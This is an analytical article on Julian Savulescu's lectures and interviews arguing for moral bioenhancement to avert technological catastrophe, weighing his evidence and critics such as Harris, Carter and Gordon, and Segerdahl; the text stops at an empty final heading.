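# Julian Savulescu's interviews and public lectures on moral enhancement and technological catastrophe

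## Who Savulescu is and where he has made his case

Julian Savulescu is an Australian philosopher and bioethicist. He argues that human moral psychology, which evolved in small groups of hunter-gatherers, is poorly suited to the technology people now control, and that science should help to improve that psychology. He developed the argument with the Swedish philosopher Ingmar Persson in academic work that began with a 2008 paper and led to a 2012 book. From 2009 he also presented it at festivals, on radio programmes and podcasts, and in magazines.

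Savulescu took his medical degree at Monash University in Melbourne, according to the biography in RNZ's *The ethics of human enhancement* (2017), a New Zealand radio listing. As a student he chose Peter Singer's lectures on practical ethics as an extra subject. In Mihailov's *Interview with Julian Săvulescu* (2013), for a Romanian philosophy journal, he recalled Singer asking the medical students how, if they accepted abortion, a baby's right to life could depend on whether it was inside or outside the uterus. He was impressed by how Singer began with premises his listeners already held and followed them wherever they led. Savulescu had meant to become a psychiatrist, but when he met patients with schizophrenia he saw how little the treatments of the time could do. Scholarships took him to Oxford to study with Derek Parfit, one of the leading moral philosophers of the period.

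He then went back to Australia to set up a programme on ethics and genetics at the Murdoch Institute, a genetics research centre. Its director, Bob Williamson, had pursued him for the post and expected him to deal with the press. When Savulescu said he did not want to talk on the radio, Williamson told him it was part of the job.

In 2002, at 37 by his own account, Savulescu took up the Uehiro Chair in Practical Ethics at Oxford. A year later he founded the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics with money from a Japanese foundation, and in 2013 he called the centre his biggest achievement. He edited the *Journal of Medical Ethics* for twelve years over two terms. In 2022 he moved to the National University of Singapore, where he holds a chair in medical ethics and directs the Centre for Biomedical Ethics.

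The magazine interview *The Philosopher Who Says We Should Play God* (2015), in Nautilus, describes him as a protégé of Singer, which is accurate about his method but less so about his doctrine. Singer is a utilitarian, who holds that people should do whatever produces the most wellbeing overall. Savulescu told Mihailov that he gives weight to freedom as well as wellbeing, and that he asks people to make small sacrifices that greatly benefit others but doesn't require them to do the most good possible. In Protopapadakis's *"Ethical Minefields" and the Voice of Common Sense* (2019), published in a Greek philosophy journal, he said more bluntly that he is not a utilitarian, because he does not believe he ought to give one of his kidneys to someone who needs it.

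### What he means by enhancement

Savulescu's interest in enhancement grew out of his jobs. At the genetics institute, he saw how embryo selection might improve children's abilities as well as their health. He was then shocked to learn from a student project how common and effective doping was. At Oxford, he turned his attention to drugs and other ways of improving thought.

Many people use "enhancement" to mean improving a function that is already in the normal range. Raising an IQ of 60 is then treatment and raising an IQ of 80 is enhancement, because doctors place the boundary of intellectual disability at 70. Savulescu told Winsby (2018), in *Should human enhancement be a moral imperative*, that he prefers what he calls a welfarist definition. A change in someone's biology or psychology is an enhancement if it tends to increase wellbeing in that person's circumstances. Under this definition,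 the line at 70 loses its moral importance, and whether a sharper memory or stronger empathy is an enhancement depends on how it affects the person's life.

Cognitive enhancement improves memory, attention or reasoning. Savulescu's plainest example, in TED's *As a species, we have a moral obligation to enhance ourselves* (2014), is iodised salt. A fetus whose mother lacks iodine may lose 10 to 15 IQ points, and iodising salt costs two or three cents per person a year. The example is useful because it is uncontroversial. It also shows that cognitive enhancement does not in itself make people morally better or worse, since they can use the added intelligence for any purpose.

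Moral enhancement is any deliberate improvement of people's motives, judgement or behaviour towards others. Most of it is old and familiar. In *Moral Enhancement*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) give the example of campaigns by Oxfam and Friends of the Earth that vividly portray how selfish conduct harms people far away.

Moral bioenhancement pursues the same end by biological means, such as drugs, genetic selection or devices that act on the brain. Savulescu's example for Winsby was propranolol, a beta blocker that reduced implicit racial bias in a study run by his doctoral student Sylvia Terbeck. He added that he was not proposing propranolol for everyone, but cited the study as a sign that a change in the body can alter a moral attitude.

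Savulescu told Protopapadakis that Ritalin improves impulse control and reduces spontaneous aggression in people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, so he classes it as both a cognitive and a moral enhancer. The 2008 paper, however, depends on the two kinds of enhancement being separable.

### From the 2008 paper to the book

In "The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement," published in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, Persson and Savulescu worried that greater intelligence also means greater power to do harm. Better thinking speeds up science, and scientific progress makes nuclear, biological and other weapons easier to build. Small groups, and eventually individuals, then gain a power that only a few governments once had.

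Two further premises make this alarming. The first is that harming is easier than helping. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) give the example of a driver, who could kill several people on any ordinary day by steering into a crowd but will probably never have the chance to save as many. The second is that a population of billions will contain some people who want to cause mass harm, even if they are only a tiny fraction of humanity. Cognitive enhancement gives these people better tools but, on this argument, does nothing to change what they want.

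The conclusion was more guarded than the title. They wrote that faster scientific progress is worse "in one respect" until effective means of moral enhancement exist. They granted that cognitive enhancement also has benefits and did not try to weigh these against the risks. They thought biomedical moral enhancement was possible in principle but probably distant, and asked that any research into cognitive enhancement go together with research into moral enhancement.

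The British philosopher John Harris (2011), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, read Persson and Savulescu's 2008 paper as a call to halt cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement was infallible and compulsory. He objected that moral enhancement must itself consist largely of better thinking. Persson and Savulescu replied that a halt would make no sense for people who regard moral bioenhancement as urgent, since finding it in time may require the science that cognitive enhancement would accelerate. Harris's reading had some basis, because the 2008 paper did say that there was a reason not to support cognitive enhancement in the foreseeable future. But one reason against supporting it doesn't settle the question, and on this point the reply succeeds.

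By then the pair had gone further in a later paper, speculating that technological development became a change for the worse, all things considered, around the middle of the twentieth century, when it first gave people the means to end worthwhile life on Earth. They added that this judgement holds for as long as people cannot handle those means responsibly.

Oxford University Press published *Unfit for the Future: The Need for Moral Enhancement* in the summer of 2012. In a review titled *Unfit for the Future*, Hauskeller (2012), a philosopher sceptical of the whole enhancement project, found little in the book's 139 pages that Savulescu and his co-author had not already argued in papers since 2008. The book did look beyond the lone attacker with a terrible weapon to climate change, mass starvation and environmental destruction, which can happen without anyone intending harm. It also discussed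 the reluctance of voters in liberal democracies to accept the sacrifices that would help. Savulescu had presented this wider argument to audiences before the book appeared. In Oxford in February 2010, he spoke of a "Bermuda Triangle of extinction" whose corners were technological power, liberal democracy and human moral nature.

Hauskeller was most struck by the change in Savulescu, who until then had been one of the best-known advocates of enhancement. The book called research into extending life beyond about 120 years "arguably misguided". When Savulescu warned against synthetic biology in *Times Higher Education* that year, readers denounced him as a bioluddite.

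Savulescu was already recommending moral improvement in August 2007, when he gave a lecture in Sydney. In a summary of the lecture by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank, character and morality came last in a list of things worth improving, after IQ, behaviour and mood. He presented them as benefits to individuals and society. Two years later, in the same city, he presented moral improvement as a matter of survival. He also kept his older enthusiasms, telling Nautilus in 2015 that he wanted to live as long as possible. He speaks only for himself in interviews, so his remarks may not all match the book he wrote with Persson.

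### The public record

Savulescu's 2009 lecture at the Festival of Dangerous Ideas was titled "Genetically Enhance Humanity or Face Extinction". The title presents two options, but the summary in IEET's *Genetically Enhance Humanity or Face Extinction* (2009) lists three ways to avoid annihilation: altering our political institutions, severely restraining our technology, or changing our own nature. He used almost the same title the next year for a seminar at St Cross College, Oxford, and the University of Oxford's *Unfit for Life* (2010) repeats the three options.

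That seminar is the only lecture in the table below with a published transcript, which was generated by software. The University of Oxford's transcript (2010) contains the phrase "easier to hum than to benefit", where Savulescu plainly said "harm" in a remark about the past, and it credits a well-known example about a rowing boat to "Zoom", apparently the philosopher David Hume. Readers can nearly always work out the meaning, but individual words are less reliable.

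Other talks survive as sound or video. The Adelaide Festival of Ideas' *The Case for Perfection* (2011) links to a recording and asks whether there is an urgent need to morally enhance humanity. In November 2011 he spoke at the BBC's Free Thinking festival in Gateshead. BBC Radio 3's *The Moral Obligation to Improve* (2011) summarises him as saying that survival requires cognitive and moral enhancement, "possibly of whole populations"; the quoted words are the broadcaster's. The Oxford Martin School's *The need for moral enhancement* (2013) briefly lists the video of his TEDxBarcelona talk. *Save humanity from the human* (2013), from Uppsala University's Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics, criticises that talk. For a talk to the Oxford Forum for Medical Humanities there is only an advance notice, the Oxford Martin School's *Unfit for life* (2012). It says that he "will discuss" terrorism,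 global poverty and climate change as results of human choice, so it is evidence only of what he planned to say.

The printed interviews are the most reliable sources, although TED edited its text from a telephone call. The most recent, Savulescu and Giannopoulou (2025), appeared in *Conatus*, the Greek journal that published the 2019 interview, and adds artificial intelligence to the older themes. Its title, *To Be Human is to Be Better*, reuses a line from one of Savulescu's early papers on doping in sport.

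| Date | Statement | Form in which it survives |
|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | "Genetically Enhance Humanity or Face Extinction", Festival of Dangerous Ideas, Sydney Opera House | Two-part video and summary from IEET |
| 22 February 2010 | "Unfit for Life", St Cross Special Ethics Seminar, Oxford | Video of 39 minutes and machine-made transcript |
| 1 June 2011 (date of listing) | Interview with Nigel Warburton on moral enhancement | Audio of 24 minutes |
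| 8 October 2011 | "The Case for Perfection", Adelaide Festival of Ideas | Audio and event notice |
| November 2011 (broadcast on the 15th) | "The Moral Obligation to Improve", BBC Free Thinking festival, Gateshead | Audio of 45 minutes and summary from BBC Radio 3 |
| 25 May 2012 | "Unfit for life: the need for moral bioenhancement", Oxford Forum for Medical Humanities | Event notice only |
| July/August 2012 | "Moral Enhancement", *Philosophy Now*, with Persson | Full article, based on the book |
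| July 2013 | "The Need for Moral Enhancement", TEDxBarcelona | Video of about 15 minutes |
| 2013 | Interview with Emilian Mihailov, *Romanian Journal of Analytic Philosophy* | Full text |
| 19 February 2014 | Interview with David Webber, TED Ideas | Edited text |
| 31 August 2015 | Interview with Steve Paulson, *Nautilus* | Published text |
| March 2018 (published 16 April) | Interview with Meghan Winsby, Rotman Institute of Philosophy, Canada | Published text |
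| 2019 | Interview with Evangelos Protopapadakis, *Conatus* | Full text; its first page misprints the year as 2018 |
| 2025 | Interview with Phaedra Giannopoulou, *Conatus* | Published text, pages 299–309 |

Two of Nigel Warburton's interviews with Savulescu are easy to confuse. The 24-minute interview on moral enhancement belongs to Oxford's Uehiro series. The University of Oxford's *Savulescu interview* (2011) gives its topic and length but none of his words, since it has no transcript and links to audio on another site. The other interview is about designer babies and whether parents may select for advantageous genes (Philosophy Bites, 2012). It comes from the series *Bioethics Bites* and was reissued in April 2012 by its sister podcast *Philosophy Bites*, which Warburton co-hosts.

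The *Practical Ethics* blog, which the Uehiro Centre runs, publishes posts by Savulescu and by others, so authorship needs checking there too. Savulescu's post of 28 November 2018 criticises He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who had announced the birth of gene-edited babies. The post bears only indirectly on moral enhancement. Savulescu cited it to Protopapadakis while arguing that people need to be "much more moral and wise" in using powerful technology, and he complained that even some respected scientists had defended gene editing with superficial arguments. Andersson's *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*, a 2014 guest post by a master's student at Gothenburg, opposes moral enhancement.

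When Mihailov asked him in 2013 whether arguments reach the public, Savulescu said he did not think he had a huge impact on public debate, and he doubted that anyone did. But he thought philosophers' arguments on euthanasia were gradually changing laws, and he noted that friends and relatives of his with no training in philosophy read Singer's books. He also conceded that metaphor and appeals to emotion often change minds more effectively than a good argument, which may help to explain his use of the Bermuda Triangle metaphor. He had by then spent ten years arguing against zero tolerance of doping in sport, and he reported little progress.

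## Why he says human nature threatens human survival

Savulescu gave his fullest public statement of the argument in the 2010 seminar at St Cross College. He began with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had asked internet users how the human race could last another hundred years. Hawking then gave his own answer, that humanity would be safe in the long run only if it spread into space, which would take at least a century. Until then, he said, people had to be careful, and "perhaps we must hope that genetic engineering will make us wise and less aggressive".

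Savulescu described Hawking's question as a poll from "about a year or so ago". It was an open question on Yahoo Answers, which had drawn nearly 17,000 replies when CBS News' *Stephen Hawking Poses A Big Question* reported on it. It was also older than he remembered, since The Register's *People still too human for Stephen Hawking* (2006) quoted and ridiculed Hawking's answer three and a half years before the seminar. The columnist compared Hawking's hope to eugenics and thought it foolish to be ashamed of human nature at all. Savulescu granted that the idea "seems fantastic" and set out to make it plausible. He went further than Hawking, saying that human nature is the greatest threat to humanity this century.

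Savulescu asked whether people are "fit" for the future, meaning whether their dispositions suit the world they live in, judged by some valuable outcome, which in this talk was survival. He described a "Bermuda Triangle of extinction" whose three corners are technological power, liberal democracy and moral nature. These combine to produce two kinds of disaster. A few malicious people may use a terrible weapon, or billions of ordinary people may fail to cooperate. Liberal democracy matters mainly to the second kind.

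### Destructive power in many hands

During the Cold War, only a few people could have launched a nuclear attack. Savulescu predicted that in "perhaps a decade or two" hundreds of thousands of people, if not millions, would be able to cause enormous devastation, and that only one of them would need to do it. He started with the student who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech with two handguns, then moved on to poorly secured nuclear material. Biological weapons frightened him more because they are cheaper and easier to make. His example was a team of Australian researchers who tried to control plagues of mice by making the animals infertile and accidentally produced a far deadlier mouse virus. He expected that individuals would soon be able to do something comparable with a human disease. The accident is good evidence that destructive power is growing, but better motives would not have prevented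 it, since the researchers meant no harm.

The astronomer Martin Rees had described much the same future in *Times Higher Education* in 2003. He imagined millions of people with a finger on the button of a doomsday machine, so that one person's irrational act, or even mistake, could kill everyone. But he thought the world might never reach that point, just as nobody can build a very high house of cards. Long before then, millions of people would be able to cause events on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks, and society might decay under the repeated shocks, though this would fall short of extinction.

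Savulescu blurred the difference between the collapse of civilisation and human extinction when he cited Rees for a roughly 50% chance of "annihilating ourselves this century". Rees's book put the odds at "no better than 50-50 that our present civilisation on earth will survive" until 2100, as quoted in Tickell's 2003 review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*. A civilisation can collapse and leave many millions of people alive, so Rees's odds are little guide to the risk of extinction. The mistake is understandable, because the publisher had subtitled the book *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*. Tickell thought the odds too gloomy even for civilisation. In a later interview, published in CSER's *Sunday Times interview Martin Rees*, Rees spoke of a "bumpy ride" and said that people would be lucky to escape some catastrophic setbacks. Savulescu also told his audience that scholarly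 estimates of self-destruction ran from 20 to 50%, but the upper figure does not belong in that range if it came from Rees.

The argument doesn't need a precise estimate, because small individual risks add up quickly. The following illustration is not Savulescu's. If a million people each independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a global disaster over some period, the probability that none of them did so would be 0.999999 raised to the millionth power, or about 37%, leaving a 63% chance of at least one disaster. If moral enhancement halved every person's chance, the total would fall to about 39%. Lowering it to 1% would require cutting every person's chance by 99%.

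These reductions assume that everybody takes part. If ten people each have a one-in-ten chance of causing the disaster and everyone else has none, the overall risk is about 65%. It stays there if those ten refuse enhancement, even if everyone else becomes kinder. Savulescu's own account of dangerous people fits this case better, because the people he describes have little reason to volunteer for moral enhancement. He spent several minutes of the lecture on psychopaths, who by his figures make up a quarter of prison inmates in England and America, and he described a young Texan who had set out to become the worst serial killer in the state's history.

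Torres (2017), in *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks*, argued that enhancement could reduce the threat from some kinds of malicious agent but appreciably increase the threat from others. For example, someone who believes that justice demands mass killing may become more determined if a drug strengthens their sense of justice. Torres concluded that moral bioenhancement should be either compulsory or unavailable to the public. The risk of making some attackers more dangerous weakens the link between Savulescu's most frightening examples and his remedy, and his lecture does not answer it.

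### Whether greater intelligence adds to the danger

In the lecture Savulescu repeated the 2008 paper's worry about cognitive enhancement. He read out remarks by parents of psychopaths. One parent described an 18-year-old son as extremely bright, "which actually makes it more lethal". Savulescu returned to this remark when discussing drugs that improve concentration and memory. He expected such drugs to become very powerful, and said again that moral enhancement would have to accompany them.

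In *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, the philosophers Carter and Gordon object that nobody can separate the two kinds of enhancement in this way. They accuse Persson and Savulescu of treating better thinking as merely accumulating knowledge. One of their examples is Derek, who memorises sports statistics until he can no longer manage his friendships or make sensible everyday decisions. He knows more facts than most people, but his intellectual life is going badly because he lacks wisdom. Most writers on wisdom hold that a wise person cannot be wicked. If cognitive enhancement properly aims at wisdom, it also aims at something morally good.

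Persson and Savulescu also give a reason for Harris's view that moral enhancement must consist largely of better thinking. They place altruism and a sense of justice at the centre of morality, along with emotions such as gratitude, anger and remorse. According to a widely held theory, emotions involve judgements. A grateful person, for example, judges that somebody has done them a favour.

Carter and Gordon are right that the categories overlap, as Savulescu's lecture shows. He said cognitive enhancement was one way to make people wiser, since it would help them see the consequences of their decisions. But a drug that improves memory does not make people wise just because philosophers count wisdom as part of good thinking, and it would still help a would-be attacker master the necessary science. Savulescu could keep his worry and still accept Carter and Gordon's suggestion, which is to drop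 the labels and ask what each enhancement improves, how it will affect the way people treat one another, and whether it raises the risk from destructive technology.

### A morality made for small groups

Savulescu thought the situation was in many ways "even worse" with ordinary people than with psychopaths. He meant the moral feelings and habits people actually have, not the theories philosophers defend. He thought these habits had changed little over a couple of hundred thousand years. They evolved because they helped small groups cooperate and pass on their genes.

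Savulescu cited the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who holds that people cooperate with at most about 150 others, including about five very close companions and another fifteen or so to whom they are moderately close. Groups of this size can police themselves. In David Hume's example of the rowing boat, when one rower stops, the boat goes in circles and everyone can see why. In a larger crew nobody notices a slacker, and people begin to free ride, benefiting from the others' work without contributing. Distrust of strangers protected early groups from free riders, since anyone who did favours for everyone would soon have been exploited. Savulescu saw xenophobia as a remnant of this defence.

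He traced other limits to the same conditions. Early tools affected only the immediate surroundings, so people had little need to care about the distant future. They also learned to feel for individuals they could see. Nobody can vividly imagine the suffering of a hundred people, let alone a million, so sympathy does not grow with the number of victims.

The belief that harming is worse than failing to help has a similar explanation. Killing or injuring a neighbour was always easier than saving one, so groups needed strong rules against harm and developed no comparable right to aid. People came to feel responsible in proportion to what they had directly caused. Savulescu told the audience that he saw no real moral difference between acts and omissions. His evolutionary explanation does not prove him right, because explaining why people hold a belief does not show whether it is true. Readers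 who think the difference is real will see this belief as less of a defect than he did.

He cited foreign aid as evidence that these limits still operate. He said that in 2008 only Sweden, Luxembourg, Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands met the United Nations target of 0.7% of national income. The average among rich countries was 0.47%, and the United States and Japan gave about 0.2%. He also quoted an estimate, credited to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that Americans value a life in a poorer nation at one two-thousandth of an American life. Some of his other figures were less precise. He compared American spending on aid and on the war on terror from memory, and after saying that the income gap between the richest and poorest countries had reached 72 to 1 by 1999, he added that he was "sure it's doubled since then".

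The aid figures show that rich countries give little, but they are weaker evidence about biology. Swedes and Americans presumably share the same evolved psychology, yet by his numbers Sweden gave at least three times the share of its income that the United States did. Politics and culture must account for much of that difference.

The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan make a general objection along these lines. They compare hostility to outsiders with the armour that some water fleas grow only if they detect a predator's chemicals in the water. People similarly become exclusive when their surroundings suggest a threat from other groups, and more inclusive when they feel secure. They argue that the spread of human rights and of laws against cruelty to animals shows how far people's concern can widen. On this view, reducing disease, scarcity and ethnic conflict would do more good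 than altering anyone's brain.

In *Moral hard-wiring and moral enhancement* (2017), Persson and Savulescu replied that Powell and Buchanan had confused what societies declare with what they do. European Union law requires member states to pay full regard to the welfare of animals, yet those states breed and kill billions of them for food. Persson and Savulescu also said that the water-flea model may explain racism, but doesn't explain why people in safe and wealthy countries still care more for their relatives than for strangers, more for a named victim than for a statistical one, and more for this year than for the next century.

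This second reply is a good defense of much of the diagnosis, but it does less to show that the limits are fixed. Persson and Savulescu call a trait hard-wired if it has a genetic basis and appears in normal social conditions, which leaves open whether unusual conditions could change it. They also conceded that no biomedical treatment yet exists for many of these traits, and that social and cultural methods may matter more. In the lecture, Savulescu had seen "no reason to be optimistic" about human psychology.

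Some people who reject moral enhancement still support Savulescu's basic diagnosis. Hauskeller, who has doubts about enhancement, wrote that he would have liked to find fault with the diagnosis but that it was "probably correct". Harris, who had objected to moral enhancement, later debated Savulescu in public. Cook reported in *Savulescu and Harris debate enhancing morality* that the two agreed on most of the key ideas, especially that a hunter-gatherer psychology leaves people unfit for the complexity of modern life.

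### Climate change and the failure to cooperate

Savulescu's main example of collective failure was climate change, which he presented as a tragedy of the commons. Herdsmen who share a pasture will ruin it unless they limit their grazing, but each has reason to hold back only if he trusts enough of the others to do the same. Villagers know one another and can spot a cheat, but billions of strangers share the atmosphere. Each person's emissions make no perceptible difference, so the ordinary rule against causing harm does not restrain anyone. People's limited concern for the future and for those far away makes matters worse, because the worst effects will come later and fall mainly on people in Africa and Southeast Asia.

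He then asked whether people would accept a lower standard of living. He cited a survey in which 52% of Americans would not pay an extra $50 a month per household to comply with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and only 11% would pay $100. He concluded that people "are selfish" and "don't care about strangers". But the survey doesn't show indifference, since as many as 48% were willing to pay $600 a year, largely for the benefit of people they will never meet. It does show that willingness falls steeply as the price rises, which is a serious political obstacle.

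There is also a gap in the reasoning. Savulescu said that when one person's contribution becomes negligible, that person has no altruistic reason to make it. If so, stronger altruism would not help, because a more caring person's contribution would still be negligible. He suggested that a sense of fairness might still motivate people, since it is unfair to benefit from other people's restraint. Moral enhancement would then have to strengthen fairness towards anonymous strangers, which is a narrower task than making people kinder. It has one advantage over preventing terrorism, though, because emissions fall if most people cooperate, even when a minority refuses.

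It is less clear that climate change belongs in an argument about extinction. Tickell, a committed environmentalist, wrote that population growth, pollution and climate change were getting worse but did not threaten the survival of civilisation, let alone that of the species. Savulescu and Persson argued in their 2012 article that environmental damage makes resources scarce, that scarcity makes wars more likely, and that countries now have weapons that could end worthwhile life on Earth. This is possible, but each step is uncertain. Global poverty has an even weaker connection with extinction, and Savulescu uses it in the lecture as evidence of what people are like.

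### Why liberal democracy is one of the corners

Liberal neutrality is the principle that the state should not favour one conception of the good life over others. Savulescu complained that a state which follows this principle has a poor basis for coordination. It can't easily tell citizens to consume less or care more about their descendants, because it is supposed to stay neutral on such values. He thought the problem was worst in cases like climate change, where each person adds a tiny amount to a harm that falls on distant strangers. He also expected strains to grow as societies tolerated a wider range of values.

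His one example of a better performance was China, which he said had removed lead from petrol "vastly more rapidly than any Western country". The comparison proves little, because Western democracies removed the lead too. China's ability to act quickly also had not led it to limit its carbon dioxide emissions, the problem he cared about most, and by 2010 it had become the world's largest emitter.

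In the 2012 article, Savulescu and Persson wrote, "Democracy is likely to fail." Their argument there is better, and it depends more on elections than on neutrality. Effective climate laws would require voters to give up comfort for people not yet born, against the wishes of powerful industries, and a politician who passed such laws would probably not win a second term.

Savulescu and Persson also challenged a mathematical defence of democracy, the jury theorem. If each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters err independently, the majority in a large group will almost certainly be right. With 10,001 voters who each have a 51% chance of being right, for example, the majority is right about 98% of the time. They pointed out that the theorem also works in reverse. If a bias towards the near future lowers each voter's chance to 49%, the majority will be right only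 about 2% of the time.

The mathematics is correct, and it removes an easy reason for confidence in voters. But it does not support the article's suggestion that voters will almost certainly choose badly. The theorem gives near-certainty, in either direction, only if voters err independently, and people who share biases, newspapers and party loyalties tend to make the same mistakes. Voters can also change their minds as they see a policy's effects.

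This part of the argument led some readers to suspect that the authors wanted a dictatorship. When commenters on his review made that charge, Hauskeller replied that the book explicitly rejects authoritarian government as undesirable and unfeasible. He read it as arguing that people who want to keep liberal democracy should look for ways to make voters morally better. Savulescu was less reassuring in the lecture, where he listed more surveillance, less privacy, an end to political neutrality and even the segregation of dangerous people as steps a society "could" take, without endorsing or rejecting them.

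### The TEDx talk and the charge of preaching

Savulescu made the argument in a fifteen-minute talk at TEDxBarcelona in 2013. Pär Segerdahl, writing on the blog of Uppsala's Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics, thought it sounded archaic. He compared Savulescu to fire-and-brimstone preachers, who had always told people that the end was near, that their own moral failure was the cause, and that they must convert. Segerdahl thought the slides made this message look modern and scientific. He complained that Savulescu left out contrary evidence, and wasn't surprised that the audience looked dejected.

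Sounding like a sermon doesn't make a warning false. Segerdahl also exaggerated when he summarized the message as "Only a moral pill can save us now". Savulescu and Persson had written the year before that biomedical methods might be no more effective than education or social reform, and that they wanted these methods to add to moral education, not replace it.

The complaint about one-sided evidence is fairer, at least judging by the 2010 lecture. Savulescu said there that global problems require a degree of cooperation that has never occurred in human history. Yet he mentioned the eradication of smallpox only to explain how dangerous the disease would be if it returned. Countries on both sides of the Cold War had worked together to eradicate it, without any change to human psychology. Carter and Gordon note that Harris had earlier cited the campaigns against smallpox and polio to dispute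 the claim that causing great harm is easier than doing great good. The smallpox example refutes the sweeping version of Savulescu's claim, but it does not settle the climate question, since vaccination required far less of rich countries than accepting a lower standard of living would.

One of Segerdahl's readers, Daniel Pallarés, had heard Savulescu make the same case at a congress in Valencia the year before. He answered that people need a method for reaching agreement through dialogue, and that nobody should impose a solution on them. Segerdahl agreed and asked how people who cannot cooperate on global problems could cooperate to distribute moral enhancement. "If global moral enhancement succeeds, we prove that we didn't need it," he wrote. That doesn't follow, because governments might well agree to offer their citizens a cheap treatment while refusing to cut consumption, which would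 cost them much more. Savulescu and Persson did admit that human beings in their present "morally-inept state" would have to develop the treatment and decide how to use it.

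## What he proposes and whether it would take away freedom

Savulescu's proposal is more modest than some of his titles suggest. The title of his 2009 lecture described a choice for humanity between genetic enhancement and extinction. Four months later, at St Cross College, he described research on two brain chemicals that influence cooperation and added that this was "obviously not the solution to global warming or psychopathy", according to the University of Oxford's transcript. He said that biological methods might not be the most effective at present, but that they could become very important and society shouldn't exclude them.

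Savulescu goes further in his academic work. In their 2011 reply to Harris, Persson and Savulescu wrote that if morality cannot improve enough without moral bioenhancement, people should seek and apply it. They admitted that the techniques were "not imminent" and that finding them would take "quite possibly too much time". In a passage of the 2012 book that Andersson quotes, they conceded that nobody had yet found a sufficiently precise method and that perhaps nobody ever would. These admissions make the proposal more believable as a research programme but less useful as a way to prevent catastrophe. Savulescu expected individuals to gain enormous destructive power within a decade or two, so a treatment that takes fifty years to develop would come too late.

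In the 2013 *Interview with Julian Săvulescu*, he called for a "Manhattan project of the future of humanity", devoted to preserving it. He had just been discussing artificial intelligence, the internet and the work of Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who studies threats to humanity's long-term future. He wanted systematic research on all such questions, rather than a plan to develop morality pills, and said that if he ran the European Union he would give this work 10% of the research budget. A year later he told TED that when science offers a way to understand or overcome moral limitations, "we ought to at least do research into it". He also said that parents have a moral obligation to select embryos for traits such as self-control and some degree of empathy. But if he were having a child then, he would have used genetics only to exclude major diseases, because the field was "too immature".

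### The evidence from twins, genes and drugs

Savulescu presented most of his biological evidence in the 2010 lecture. He began with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a reward and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Chimpanzees, he said, will accept two raisins while their partner takes eight. People usually reject offers that are far from equal, though some will accept a split of six to four or seven to three. By his account, identical twins separated at birth agreed on what they would accept much more often than fraternal twins or unrelated people did, and researchers concluded that the sense of fairness was at least 40% genetic.

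The 40% figure estimates how much genes account for differences between people in a particular population. It does not mean that genes fix 40% of anyone's sense of fairness, and it does not identify a gene or drug that would change it. It is also unclear whether an enhancer should make people more or less likely to reject unfair offers. Someone who rejects a seven-to-three split gives up money to punish unfair treatment of himself. Solving the problems that worry Savulescu requires people to care about unfairness to others, which the responder's choice doesn't measure.

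His next example was a Dutch family in which half the men had committed violent crimes such as arson, assault and rape. Geneticists traced the pattern to a mutation in a gene for monoamine oxidase, an enzyme that breaks down certain neurotransmitters. Savulescu then described a large study of New Zealand men by the researcher Caspi, which found that men who had "this mutation" and had also suffered early deprivation were much more likely to become antisocial or go to prison than men with only one of the two. But he had just said that no other family was known to have the mutation, so the New Zealanders must have carried a different variant of the gene.

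He suggested that parents could screen embryos for the mutation, that children at risk could receive more social support, or, "more controversially", that society could segregate offenders who carried it. The finding as he described it favours social support, because if the variant is harmful mainly when combined with mistreatment, protecting children from mistreatment would remove much of the danger without altering or selecting genes.

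The two brain chemicals were serotonin and oxytocin. Savulescu said that people with low serotonin tend to be more aggressive, and that drugs that raise it, such as Prozac, make people more cooperative. Oxytocin makes people more willing to trust others and keeps them trusting after a betrayal. Andersson doubted that either was a moral enhancer. A drug like Prozac may change how people respond to unfair offers, but he thought it hard to tell a stronger sense of justice from a shorter temper. He also couldn't see what trust had to do with the problem. He has a good case on oxytocin, because Savulescu argued in the same lecture that suspicion protects groups from free riders. A hormone that preserves trust after betrayal might only make cooperative people easier to exploit.

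Terbeck's propranolol study comes closer to addressing a moral defect. But it concerned implicit racial bias, which appears in association tests even among people with strong anti-racist beliefs, and reducing that bias does not show that someone will treat strangers more fairly.

Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, objected in general terms that a drug may change behaviour and emotions in ways people welcome, but that calling the change "moral enhancement" assumes more. Persson and Savulescu themselves set a demanding standard in a 2016 paper, where they wrote that enhancing sympathy means enabling people to feel more of it "in response to reasons for it". None of the effects in the lecture clearly meets that standard. Savulescu called the hormone treatment that lowers paedophiles' sex drive "simply a modification of their behaviour".

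### Whether more empathy would help

Empathy is one of the traits Savulescu most often proposes to strengthen, but some writers on morality think it is overrated. Persson and Savulescu replied to two of them, Paul Bloom and Jesse Prinz, in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy* (2017). They conceded that empathy favours people who are close by and that it cannot take in large numbers, but argued that empathising means imagining what somebody else feels, which people can do on purpose. A person can decide to picture life in a distant famine, so reason can direct empathy towards people it would otherwise miss.

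Savulescu told Winsby in 2018 that empathy is a "motivational kick-starter", because a person may work out that they ought to help and still do nothing until they feel something. He wanted to increase empathy only "to a degree" and together with cognitive enhancement, because too much empathy can paralyse people. He cited an analysis of decades of American psychological research that found a decline in empathy, especially since 2000. He said people ought to decide how much empathy they want, whether or not the decline was welcome. He admitted that knowledge of which capacities to combine was still at a "medieval stage".

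This is a reasonable defence of empathy, but it makes a drug harder to design. A pill that simply made people feel more might strengthen the bias towards friends, family and visible victims that Savulescu wants to correct. The same difficulty limits one of his favourite suggestions, making men in general more like women. He and Persson cite the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen for the claim that women have more empathy on average, and they note that men commit more murders. Raising men's empathy to the female average might well reduce violence, but it would do less about climate change or global poverty, because women already make up about half of the voters and consumers whose limited concern he complains about.

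### Whether flawed people can improve themselves

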